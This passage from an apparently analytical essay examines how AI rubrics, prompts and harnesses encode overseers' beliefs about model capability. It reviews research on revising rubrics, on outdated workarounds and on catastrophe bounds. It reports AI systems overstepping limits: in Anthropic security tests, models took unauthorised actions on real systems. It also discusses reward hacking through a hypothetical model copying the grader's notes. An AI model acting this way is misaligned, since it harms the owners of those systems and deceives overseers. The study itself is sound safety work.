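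Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". They concluded that people cannot fully settle their criteria before judging outputs, because some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen. Their 2024 study was small and qualitative, but drift has since appeared in other settings.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for drift in nutrition advice and mathematics teaching. Experts, lay people who had sought expert help in those fields, and five language models each wrote criteria after reading only the prompt, then revised them after seeing an output. The experts focused on facts and on preventing misconceptions, and often did so from the prompt alone. Lay people cared more about whether the answer was usable and well presented, and the models wrote low-level checks that the output followed the instructions.

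After the experts, lay people and models saw an output, their criteria became more similar because all three groups wrote about features of that output. The experts responded to errors and the lay people to gaps, whereas the models did neither. Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying on models alone could reinforce mistakes in the outputs and fit the criteria too closely to flawed answers.

It is hard to tell how much of this drift is discovery. An overseer who reads a review that includes a reanalysis may realise they wanted one all along, and the new criterion would then bring the rubric closer to the true objective. Another overseer may read five reviews with clumsy introductions and add a criterion about introductions, which they would never have cared about otherwise. Both changes look the same in the finished rubric. One check would be to ask a second overseer, who has not read the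 outputs, how much the new criterion matters.

Even when drift is discovery, looking at outputs only corrects beliefs about what the model does when asked for a summary. That can be very different from what it could do if asked for more.

### Fixed rubrics against revised ones

If criteria depend on outputs, a rubric written before training will describe the outputs of an earlier, weaker model. Several groups have tried revising rubrics during training to keep up with the model, usually by having a language model write the revisions.

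Shao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write long research reports with citations. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's reports, along with the search results behind them, and proposes new criteria that reward strengths the existing rubric misses or penalise faults. A judge scores the reports on the enlarged rubric, and the program keeps the new criteria on which the reports' scores differ most.

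One example is a prompt asking for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before answering. The starting rubric only required the response to mention the first paper to propose the technique. During training, some of the surveys contained Python code, which the fixed rubric did not penalise. In the run with revised rubrics, new criteria penalised irrelevant code, and the code became less common.

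This example clearly shows a rubric missing a fault, but it is a poor example of feasibility filtering, because everyone involved knew that language models can write Python. It had not occurred to them that one would put it in a survey paper. Shao and colleagues also chose a one-line rubric to make the problem easy to see. In their full training runs, where the initial rubrics were much better, removing the revisions lowered average performance by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

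Tian and colleagues made smaller changes. In their method, RARE, GPT-5.4 replaces a criterion once it is saturated with one that addresses a remaining difference between the scripts. It replaces at most three criteria at a time and leaves the others unchanged. For one prompt, all eight scripts included everything the user had requested, so the replacement criterion was whether a script explained its supernatural events. A script whose ghost turned out to be a fear of failure got zero because this left the events unexplained, while one whose ending accounted for the earlier clues kept full marks.

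A second version of RARE revises one rubric that all scripts of a given type share. The table shows how the resulting models scored, out of 100, on twelve measures that stayed the same throughout. The model scored 63.66 before training.

| Rubric during training | Separate rubric for each prompt | One rubric for each type of video |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 | 72.81 |
| Revised by an earlier method | 70.37 | 71.61 |
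| Revised by RARE | 75.80 | 73.89 |

The 75.80 comes from a version of RARE whose new criteria all target flaws. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing their source. They preferred this version's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13. The other nine were tied or unresolved.

Both earlier methods of revising a rubric did worse than leaving it unchanged, so revision evidently doesn't guarantee improvement. The method that used a separate rubric for each prompt was adapted from Shao and colleagues' method, which had helped with their research reports. Tian and colleagues may not have tuned this rival method as carefully as its inventors would have. It may also have had less to add because video scripts, unlike research reports, don't draw on a stream of new search results.

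The best evidence that the revision itself made the difference is a test in which Tian and colleagues split training runs in two. For each of three types of video, they took the model as it stood at the first revision and trained one copy with the old shared rubric and one with the new, using the same data in the same order. Averaged across the three types, the copies with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. The lead is small and comes from three starting points, but it grew, as one would expect if a missing criterion slightly reduces the gain from each step.

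In *SkillCoach*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026) revise rubrics for AI agents that use "skills", which are written procedures for tasks such as cleaning data or checking compliance. Companies increasingly give agents libraries of these skills. An agent can get the right result even after choosing the wrong skill, so the rubrics also check whether it chose the right skill, followed the steps, combined skills in the right order and checked its work.

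A language model writes the first rubric from the skills, the task and some sample runs. Another model proposes small edits after seeing more runs, and the program accepts an edit only if the rubric then does better on runs the editor has not seen. To measure the result, Zhu and colleagues had people list the points a good rubric should cover. Over 50 test cases, the rubrics' average coverage of those points rose from 71.56% to 83.70%, as judged by a third model.

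Zhu and colleagues then used the rubrics to select examples for training two small models. The models completed 16% and 28% of the test tasks when trained on examples selected with the first rubrics, and 24% and 32% with the revised rubrics. When examples were selected only by whether the final result was right, they completed 6% and 18%. The models learned by imitating the selected examples, not by earning rewards for their own attempts, so these results do not show how well the revised rubrics would work if a model were trained to score well on them.

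### Every finite rubric misses something

There is also a theoretical argument against fixed rubrics. Chen and colleagues' survey cites a 2025 proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true objective has no correlation with the rubric's scores.

Suppose a rubric for literature reviews covers only accuracy and clear prose, but the overseer cares only about whether the review reanalyses the data.

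| Review | Rubric score | Worth to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Careful summary | 5 | 0 |
| Careful reanalysis | 5 | 10 |
| Careless summary | 3 | 0 |
| Careless reanalysis | 3 | 10 |

Reviews that score 3 and reviews that score 5 are both worth 5 on average. The correlation between score and worth is zero, so this overseer can't use a higher score to pick out a better review.

Adding criteria does not solve the problem. If a rubric has $K$ criteria and there are more than $K+1$ possible answers, then each answer can be assigned a worth, not all zero, so that the worths average zero and have no correlation with the marks on any criterion. Such worths exist because these requirements are $K+1$ linear conditions on more than $K+1$ unknowns. The rubric's total score is a weighted sum of the marks, so it has no correlation with those worths either, whatever the weights.

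The argument shows that, given a rubric, one can construct an objective it misses. This does not prove that no rubric could capture a particular overseer's objective. In the example, a single criterion about reanalysis would be enough. The argument also does not show that anyone holds the missed objective, which could be an arbitrary preference, such as one for reviews with a prime number of commas.

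Chen and colleagues conclude from the proof that criteria need to vary with the task. That is reasonable, since a single rubric for poems and tax returns will fit at least one of them badly. But a revised rubric is also finite at any moment, so the same proof applies to it. Revision helps only if something brings the new criteria closer to what the overseer wants.

### New abilities or old omissions

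The evidence only partly supports the view that revising rubrics brings gains because their writers underestimated the model. A rubric limited to what its writer thought the model could do would need revising once the model could do more, but a revision can also help for several other reasons.

Forgetting is one of them. The points that SkillCoach's first rubrics missed were on a list that people had compiled from the written procedures, so the revisions recovered requirements that somebody already knew about. The same seems largely true of RARE. When a model classified 5,273 of its flaw-targeting replacements, about 60% concerned how a scene serves the story, a scene's concrete details, or how events progress. A screenwriter could have named these before training began. People leave so much out when they list their own objectives that a second attempt at a rubric would very likely improve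 on the first.

Some criteria were on the list from the start but too vague to be useful. Shao and colleagues counted a criterion as specific if it stated what the answer should contain, such as two particular benchmarks, rather than only mentioning a topic, such as "benchmarks". When a language model wrote criteria from memory, 22% were specific, compared with 56% when it searched the web first. In a comparison of fixed rubrics, 500 steps of training raised the trained model's average score from 54.7 to 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and to 56.7 with rubrics written after a search. Here the rubric improved because its writer knew more about the subject, while beliefs about what the model could do stayed the same.

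Shao and colleagues attribute the further gain from revising rubrics during training to facts that the model's own searches turned up as training went on. A reduction in vagueness probably does not explain it, because only 52% of the criteria they wrote during training were specific, a slightly smaller share than in the rubrics they wrote after a search. If they are right, the revisions partly reflect the model's new ability to find better sources.

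RARE's starting rubrics also leave some room for new abilities. GPT-5.4 wrote them by comparing eight scripts from the untrained model and noting how they differed. A quality that none of those scripts had could appear in the rubric only by luck. This is close to writing a rubric for the believed option set, except that the options come from early scripts instead of beliefs.

The researchers could measure how much each cause contributes by applying late criteria to early answers. If a criterion written at step 100 already separates the answers from step 0, the model could meet it from the start and the first rubric had left it out. If no early answer meets the criterion and many late ones do, the model has probably gained an ability. Tian and colleagues ran the reverse test, applying new criteria to scripts that the model wrote later. Of the revisions, 72% separated the scripts that had prompted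 them, 53% separated fresh scripts at the end of the first pass through the data, and 43% did so at the end of training. Some of this fall must come from the model learning to meet the criteria, but some may come from criteria that fitted the original eight scripts too closely.

These experiments show that a rubric written early is worse than one that someone keeps revising well. Feasibility filtering could produce this result, but so could ordinary forgetting, and even a complete set of such tests would not distinguish the two. None of the experiments recorded what the rubric's writer believed the model could do, and in all of them the writer was a language model.

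### What revision costs

RARE's revisions require little extra computing. Those for individual prompts added 7.8% to the number of calls to the judge and the rubric writer, and those to shared rubrics added 0.3%. But an overseer who spent five minutes checking each revision would need about 278 hours to get through the 3,336 that were accepted in a single training run for each of the three types of video.

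Scores from different stages of training also stop being comparable. When RARE replaced criteria on which eight scripts had full marks, the same scripts averaged 82% on the replacements, so the training score would have fallen even though the scripts hadn't changed. A rising score could mean that the model has improved or that the new criteria are easier. Tian and colleagues deal with this by testing every model on the same twelve measures and rejecting any revision to a shared rubric that moves the average score by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training scores were not always the best on outside tests, though within a single run the two usually rose together.

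Fixed tests bring back the original problem in a milder form, because their writers also had beliefs about what models can do. If none of the twelve measures tested an ability, they would not show the benefit of a revision that taught it.

Removing a criterion can also cause a model to stop meeting it. RARE drops a criterion once every answer satisfies it, assuming that the model will continue to do so. Tian and colleagues found that 90.4% of the scripts at the end of training still had full marks on the criteria that RARE had replaced. That rate is reassuring for a criterion about plot, but if the criterion were that a medical review contains no invented statistics, the same rate would mean that nearly one review in ten broke a rule every review had once followed. Shao and colleagues' program has a similar weakness, since it would delete the penalty for Python code as soon as the code disappeared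 from the answers. The rubric writer could restore the penalty if the code returned, but only after some answers had already earned marks with it.

The most serious risk is that the standard may come to depend on the model rather than the overseer. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) argue in *EVOLM* that people cannot supervise abilities beyond their own, so they train a model to write its own rubrics without human labels. They reward it for rubrics that lead a judge to prefer the better of two answers. One of their three methods for deciding which answer is better assumes that the model improves over time, and so treats its current answer as better than one from an earlier stage.

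Li and colleagues report that their model averaged 69.3% on twelve tests, compared with 66.7% for a model trained on rubrics by GPT-4.1. Many of those tests have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, so the assumption of steady improvement is easy to verify there. The assumption is less safe for the literature review. If the model has started copying the grader's notes, its later reviews will contain more copying than its earlier ones, and a rubric writer rewarded for scoring the later reviews higher will learn to write criteria that favour copying. On medical questions, Li and colleagues' rubrics agreed with human experts' rubrics about which of two answers was better 58.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4.1's rubrics and about 50% for random choices.

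RACE could entrench an error in a different way. When varied answers get similar scores, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, based on the old rubric's scores, and rewards the rubric writer for widening the gap between them. If the reanalysis had scored slightly lower because of its length, RACE would train the writer to produce rubrics that mark it down further. If the scores were exactly equal, a tie-breaking rule would determine which answer should come out ahead.

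An overseer can guard against this by preventing the model from changing part of the rubric. Shao and colleagues never delete the criteria they wrote before training, and Zhu and colleagues forbid edits that remove essential steps. These protections preserve what the overseer thought to write at the start, but they cannot add the criterion for a reanalysis. That criterion would have to come from an overseer who had learned that the model could do a reanalysis, or from a rubric writer that happened to see one and recognised its value.

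## Instructions that outlive the limits they were written for

Overseers also add to a specification because of what they believe a model can't do. An overseer who thinks a task is too big for the model may split it up, ask for less, or tell the model to stop and check with someone. These workarounds are often useful at the time. But unlike the rubrics that researchers revise during training, a prompt usually stays the same until somebody edits it, and the model that uses it may change several times before then.

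Suppose the overseer of the literature review does want all 400 papers covered, but thinks the model can keep track of only ten at once. They tell it to work through 40 batches of ten and then merge the 40 summaries. Only 1,800 of the 79,800 possible pairs of papers, about 2%, would be in the same batch. If two papers reported on the same patients, the model would probably miss the overlap unless both were in one batch. A newer model that could compare all 400 papers at once might miss it too, because it would still be following the instruction.

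### Workarounds in harnesses

Developers build many such workarounds into a harness, the code, prompts and tools that let a model work as an agent. An engineer at Anthropic who built a harness for writing whole applications concluded that every part of one reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone. That assumption may be wrong from the start or become wrong when a better model arrives.

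Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, filled up. Summarising the earlier work to make room did not fix this, so Anthropic's harness cleared the window completely and started a fresh agent with written notes on what remained to be done. These resets made the harness slower and more complicated, and they used extra tokens, which developers pay for. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that when the company ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early and the resets were "dead weight". Anthropic had also kept all the parts of an agent in one computing environment because earlier models could not manage several, but this arrangement later became a limitation itself.

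The application harness had three agents: a planner that turned a short request into a full specification, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that tested it. With Opus 4.5, the generator worked in sprints, building one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finished work (27 of them in one sprint), and the sprint failed if the result fell below the threshold on any criterion.

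The engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much, but its program produced a game the engineer could play. In the single agent's version, characters appeared on screen but did not respond to the controls.

After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The simpler harness built a music production program in about four hours, for $124 in tokens. The generator worked coherently for over two of those hours without sprints.

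These are a developer's case reports, not controlled studies. The two programs are different, so their costs don't show how much the simpler harness saved. The engineer also tested the harness without sprints on a new model, and Opus 4.5 might have managed without them too, in which case the assumption behind the sprints was never right. The evidence on resets is a little better, because Anthropic changed only the model. But Anthropic sells Opus as a more capable line than Sonnet, so an Opus model might never have needed resets.

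The engineer also overestimated what the model could do without help. A first attempt at simplifying the harness cut much more at once and produced worse results than the original. The engineer could not easily tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so he or she went back and removed one part at a time. The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started building straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, which found that users of the music program could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record anything.

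Whether an evaluator is worth its cost depends on how close the task is to the model's limits. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches a fault that would cost $100. If the model leaves such a fault in 30% of its programs, the check saves $20 on average. If a better model leaves one in only 5%, the check loses $5 on average. The engineer found this pattern between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but did not quantify it.

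An unnecessary workaround is hard to notice because the system still works. If the batches of ten produce decent literature reviews, the overseer has no failure to investigate and may even credit the batches for the results. They would have to remove the instruction to find out that the model no longer needs it.

### Abilities the harness left unused

Anthropic's clearest measurement of how much a harness can reduce a model's accuracy comes from web research. A harness usually copies the full result of every search or database query into the model's context, so a model that needs one column of a large table gets the whole table. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes letting the model write and run a short program that calls the tools, discards what the model does not need and returns the rest. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, this raised Opus 4.6's accuracy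 from 45.3% to 61.6%.

The model was the same in both cases, so Opus 4.6 could already filter results, but the old harness gave it no way to do so. A developer who saw only the lower score might have taken it for the model's limit. It is less clear that anyone doubted the model could filter, because copying everything is also the simplest way to build a harness.

Even a careful test can go out of date. In a different setup, Anthropic let models summarise their own past work to save space. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp whatever its budget for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. A developer who tried larger budgets with Sonnet 4.5 would have rightly concluded that they were a waste of money, but that conclusion would have been wrong for either Opus model.

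Grading criteria can depend on a model's weaknesses in the same way. The engineer at Anthropic had the evaluator score website designs on design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and gave design quality and originality more weight because Claude already did well on the other two. The weights therefore reflect Claude's weaknesses as well as what the engineer valued. If a later model produced striking designs with broken menus, the same weights would favour those designs over plainer websites that worked.

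The emphasis on originality did leave room for good options nobody had listed. The engineer asked for a museum website and had a polished but fairly conventional page by the ninth attempt. None of the criteria mentioned 3D rooms, but on the tenth attempt the model replaced the page with a 3D gallery where visitors could move between rooms through doorways.

Other instructions go out of date because a model's habits change, not its abilities. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, suggests that developers revisit instructions such as "be concise", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra tended to give detailed, formatted answers, but GPT-6.2 Astra is brief by default, so the old instruction might now make answers too short. A developer could have written it without believing that the older model couldn't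 be brief.

### What users think to ask for

A prompt is a small specification. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) define the gulf of envisioning as the distance between what a person initially intends and a prompt that makes good use of the model. They divide it into a capability gap (how to set goals the model can accomplish), an instruction gap (how to express them) and an intentionality gap (what to expect from the output).

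The capability gap covers more than mistaken beliefs about what a model can do. Much of the discussion of it concerns people who can't spell out how to do a task, such as which details a one-page summary should keep. But Subramonyam and colleagues also argue that people constantly adapt their intentions to what they believe a system can do. In their example, someone writing a Wikipedia article about chocolate imagines how a long section heading would look on the page and decides on a shorter one before typing anything. The overseer who asks for a summary of ten papers may have made a similar adjustment.

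Overseers may not correct their request after seeing the model's answer. People tend to fixate on the first solution they see and make small improvements to it, and Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that people who began with a vague idea may do this more. They also expect people who stated only a goal to have trouble judging whether the model could do better. A competent summary of ten papers could therefore make the overseer less likely to think of asking for a reanalysis.

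This is a theory based on earlier work in psychology and an analysis of three existing interfaces, and it does not measure how often people underestimate a model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists the gulf as a core design challenge and cites research showing that users consistently leave too much detail out of their prompts.

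A short prompt, however, is ambiguous evidence of what its writer thinks the model can do. Someone might write "Write a toast for Taylor" because they doubt that the model could manage anything more personal, which may underestimate it, or because they assume it will work out what to say about Taylor, which overestimates it.

Overestimating what AI tools can do can waste time. Ziems and colleagues describe a 2025 field experiment in which software developers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, contrary to the common assumption that the tools save time. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about what people request from AI, because it measured how long the work took.

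People may not immediately notice that they have asked for too much. The game program that the single agent built at Anthropic looked right until the engineer tried to play a game. When Claude acted as the evaluator, it at first identified real faults but approved the work anyway. The engineer had to revise the evaluator's prompt several times before its grades were reasonable.

Researchers could test whether people ask for less when they underestimate a model. They could ask people which tasks the model can do, record what those people request for their own work, and then show half of them the model doing something they had thought it couldn't do. If that half then asked for more than the other half, they had probably been limiting their requests because of what they believed the model could do. Dandekar and colleagues' driving experiment came close to this, but its participants only compared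 clips and could not make their own requests.

### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) acknowledges that some of the Spec's policies were there to "compensate for insufficient intelligence". For example, the Spec advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard questions that needed calculations. OpenAI says that its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

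OpenAI usually aims to keep the Spec between zero and three months ahead of its models' current behaviour. This keeps the Spec realistic, but may leave out abilities that are further off. OpenAI adds rules as new abilities arrive, as it did for autonomous agents.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and retired most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues style should adapt to each user's preferences, which depend on language, culture and the individual. This differs from the reason for removing outdated workarounds, because a single style would suit some readers badly however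 capable the model was.

OpenAI's reason for the wider revision does involve capability. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models become smarter and their actions more consequential, they need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new Spec's warning that models fail in cases people "did not fully anticipate" if they only follow instructions literally. The new Spec also tells the model to check with users about new opportunities they might want.

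Under this guidance, a model that received the request for ten papers could offer to read all 400, and the overseer could accept or refuse. To make that offer, the model has to avoid the mistake of treating the request for ten as a rejection of 400. The Spec also warns against the opposite mistake, in which a model privately decides what someone really wants. Infobae describes an example in which a model helping a user compare job offers may take into account that the user once mentioned wanting predictable hours, but has to state that assumption so the user can correct it.

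thezvi objects that instructions to love humanity and to be curious lost their own sections as part of the cuts to style guidance, although neither is a matter of style. Whether or not OpenAI was right to cut them, removing many instructions together makes it easy to lose one that mattered, as Anthropic's engineer found with the harness. The effect of the revision on behaviour is hard to judge so far, because OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec.

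### The case for detailed instructions

Better models remove only some of the reasons for writing detailed instructions. In its March account, OpenAI says public rules help people tell whether a surprising behaviour is intended or a fault, give its staff a shared vocabulary for proposing changes, and give testers a list of what to measure. A model rarely has full information about a user's situation, so a specific rule can make its answers to similar requests more predictable, even if the model could produce a good answer each time without the rule.

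OpenAI also argues that intelligence alone does not settle questions of value. An instruction to "be helpful and safe" does not specify which content a model should refuse. If the instructions stopped there, the model would decide, and people would have no written rule to debate. OpenAI expects ambiguity to cause more problems as models act more independently. The October revision fits this view because it keeps firm safety boundaries and strong defaults such as objectivity.

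Anthropic keeps some structure in its harnesses for similar reasons. If a model does everything by typing commands into a terminal, the harness receives every action, harmless or dangerous, as a line of text. If a particular action has its own tool, developers can log each use or ask the user to confirm before the model does something hard to reverse. These records remain useful as the model improves, but a restriction on access can rest on an outdated belief about what the model could do with the access it has.

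Instructions about what an overseer wants may last longer than instructions about how to achieve it. Anthropic's engineer told the planner to focus on what an application should do and leave the detailed technical decisions to the generator, because an early technical mistake could spread through everything built on it. But the distinction is not always reliable, since "be concise" describes what the developer wants and still went out of date.

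Weaker models may still need to be told how to do a task. A company that uses a cheap model for routine reviews and a stronger one for difficult reviews might need two sets of instructions, because working in batches of ten could be essential for the cheap model but hinder the stronger one.

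## Harmful options nobody forbade because they seemed impossible

A missing prohibition can do far more harm than an outdated workaround, which usually wastes some money or some of a model's ability. An overseer who believes that a system cannot do some harmful thing has no reason to penalize it, and the system may gain the ability partway through training without anyone noticing.

Training makes this omission worse than a missing reward. In the literature review, training gave the model no reason to prefer the reanalysis, but once the model had tried copying the grader's notes, training pushed it to keep doing so.

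### Surprises from simulated evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated robots, usually by copying the highest scorers with small random changes. Two involve behaviour that people had thought impossible.

NERO is a 2005 video game in which players put up walls to teach robots to walk around obstacles. During its development, the robots evolved a wiggle that took them up the walls and over the top. Lehman and colleagues write that this should have been impossible, but the wiggle relied on a little-known bug in the game's underlying software, which the developers then fixed. A rule against climbing would have seemed pointless before the robots did it.

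The other story is about a six-legged robot that had to keep walking after damage. The researchers searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a legitimate solution, and it might be useful for a robot with damaged feet. The researchers' disbelief was much the same as in any case of feasibility filtering, and nobody could have told from it whether the behaviour would be welcome.

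These stories show that such surprises happen but not how often, because Lehman and colleagues picked 32 of the best from 90 submissions. Many of the other stories involve no belief about feasibility. In one, a program designed a lens system that met every formal requirement but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Lehman and colleagues say that some solutions are so ridiculous or unexpected that experts "did not think to exclude or penalize" them. The lens resembles Yudkowsky's missing weird alternative, since nobody who wanted a camera would consider it.

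### How much a designer would have to specify

The failures in these stories were easy to fix afterwards. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what a designer would have to specify in advance if the system were so capable that its first unexpected action could be a disaster.

In their model, an outcome is everything that follows from running the system, such as the full record of what a coding agent sees over its lifetime. The environment $\rho^*$ determines how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. The true reward $r^*$ assigns every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the designer supplies a proxy $\hat r$. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent reached it.

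Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best expected worth of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, $\overline V$, is the best expected worth when an agent that knows the environment maximises a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes. Marklund and colleagues expect $\overline V$ to be near zero, because a highly capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines. Under this definition, an agent must be competent to cause a catastrophe.

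Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must carry about the true reward if the agent's expected worth is to reach $V^\dagger$:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is in bits, and the designer's message cannot be shorter than this. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and the formula uses the most attainable outcome. $\overline\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the worth whose mean is $\overline V$. The second factor measures how far apart two probabilities are:

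$$d_{\text{KL}}(\text{Bern}(p)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable. Specifying a safe outcome takes about 10 bits, because $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. But that outcome is almost certainly unattainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan that lists safe alternatives until one turns out to be attainable. That list would have about a million outcomes at 10 bits each, or about 10 million bits in total.

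Ten million bits is little more than a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, where describing one outcome might take terabytes and the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. The bound reaches that size only if safe outcomes are so rare that picking one out also takes terabytes. This is plausible for complete records of an agent's life, since most possible records would be gibberish, but the theorem does not establish it.

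The theorem also assumes that the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about the worth of any other. Real overseers can generalise. For example, one rule against leaving a closed network covers an enormous number of outcomes. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal worth, so the plan needs to list only the groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the list could still be just as long, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable. A broad group, such as every outcome in which the agent leaves outside systems alone, would be attainable almost anywhere, because an agent could get there by doing nothing, but it would also contain outcomes of very different worth. So it is still unclear how much generalisation helps.

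### Whether accurate beliefs would help

A more important assumption for feasibility filtering is that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward ($\hat r \perp \rho^* \mid r^*$). Someone who already knew what the designer wanted could learn nothing about the environment by reading the proxy.

A filtered rubric usually breaks the independence assumption. A reader who knew that the overseer would love a reanalysis, but saw none in the rubric, could infer that models probably can't produce one. If the overseer's beliefs are at all accurate, the rubric therefore contains information about the environment as well as about the overseer's wishes. The proof uses independence to separate how likely the agent is to reach an outcome from how much that outcome is worth, so it does not cover an overseer who filters the rubric.

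Accurate beliefs about what is attainable could greatly reduce the information a designer has to supply. In the example with a million outcomes, a designer who knew which ones were attainable could name one safe, attainable outcome and rank it above everything else. This would take about 10 bits of information about the designer's wishes instead of 10 million. A designer whose belief had a 90% chance of being right would get the named outcome nine times in ten, and a few alternatives would cover most of the remaining cases. If the designer's beliefs were unrelated to the truth, each named outcome would still have only a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer would need the whole list again. Marklund and colleagues do not work out these cases, which follow from the same arithmetic.

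The designer can leave out every prohibition only if the wanted outcome ranks first, so that the agent has no reason to pursue anything else. The rubric for the literature review fails because it gives its highest score to copied notes, a possibility the overseer never considered. An overseer could fix this by ensuring that nothing outscores a careful summary, but would then lose any chance of rewarding the reanalysis.

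Overseers also need accurate beliefs about what the system will be able to do once it is highly capable. An overseer who knows exactly what today's model can do may still be wrong about what it will be able to do at the end of training.

### Just enough capability

If a designer can supply only a little information, Marklund and colleagues show that limiting the agent can make that information useful. They start from $P_0$, a uniform mix of the best policies available without any knowledge, and choose the mix of policies $P$ that maximises

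$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-d_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

The first term rewards a high proxy score, the second penalises moving away from the starting mix, and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. They prove that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy and a value of $\lambda$ that together do better than $V_0$, provided only that some starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

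The literature review shows the effect if $P_0$ describes what the model does before training. Suppose the model writes a careless summary (worth 3, score 3) half the time, copies the notes (worth −10, score 6) once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise writes a careful summary (worth 5, score 5). The formula multiplies each option's probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

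| Pressure $\lambda$ | Reviews that copy the notes | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 22.9% | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 6.0 | −9.7 |

Moderate pressure helps because it replaces careless summaries with careful ones before copying becomes common. The score keeps rising throughout, so an overseer who watches only the score cannot tell where to stop. The theorem proves that a good setting exists but does not show how to find it.

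Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its original version or stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues point out that these measures also limit how much good a system can do. They suggest updating the proxy as the system works, so the designer does not have to foresee everything at the start.

### Instructions that assumed a closed network

Anthropic's security tests had no rule on scope, and their prompts mistakenly described the network as closed. This gave the models a reason to treat any real system they reached as part of the exercise.

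In July 2026, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It changed its mind in September, partly because of how one model had handled evidence that its targets were real. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of that model each piece of evidence from its run separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning in only about 1% of its actions.

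Anthropic also tested whether a rule on scope might have stopped the same model. It replayed the model's run from points close to harmful actions and inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

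The missing rule therefore mattered, but the replays do not show how well a rule written once at the start would have worked. Its effect might have faded during runs of 10 to 34 hours, or it might have worked better than the late reminder because the model would have read it before committing to a plan.

Correcting the belief about internet access would not by itself have ruled out such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and that model also took unauthorised actions online.

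Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its pre-release checks either. None of those checks included a security exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added one and says other gaps probably remain.

### Why a missing penalty can cost more

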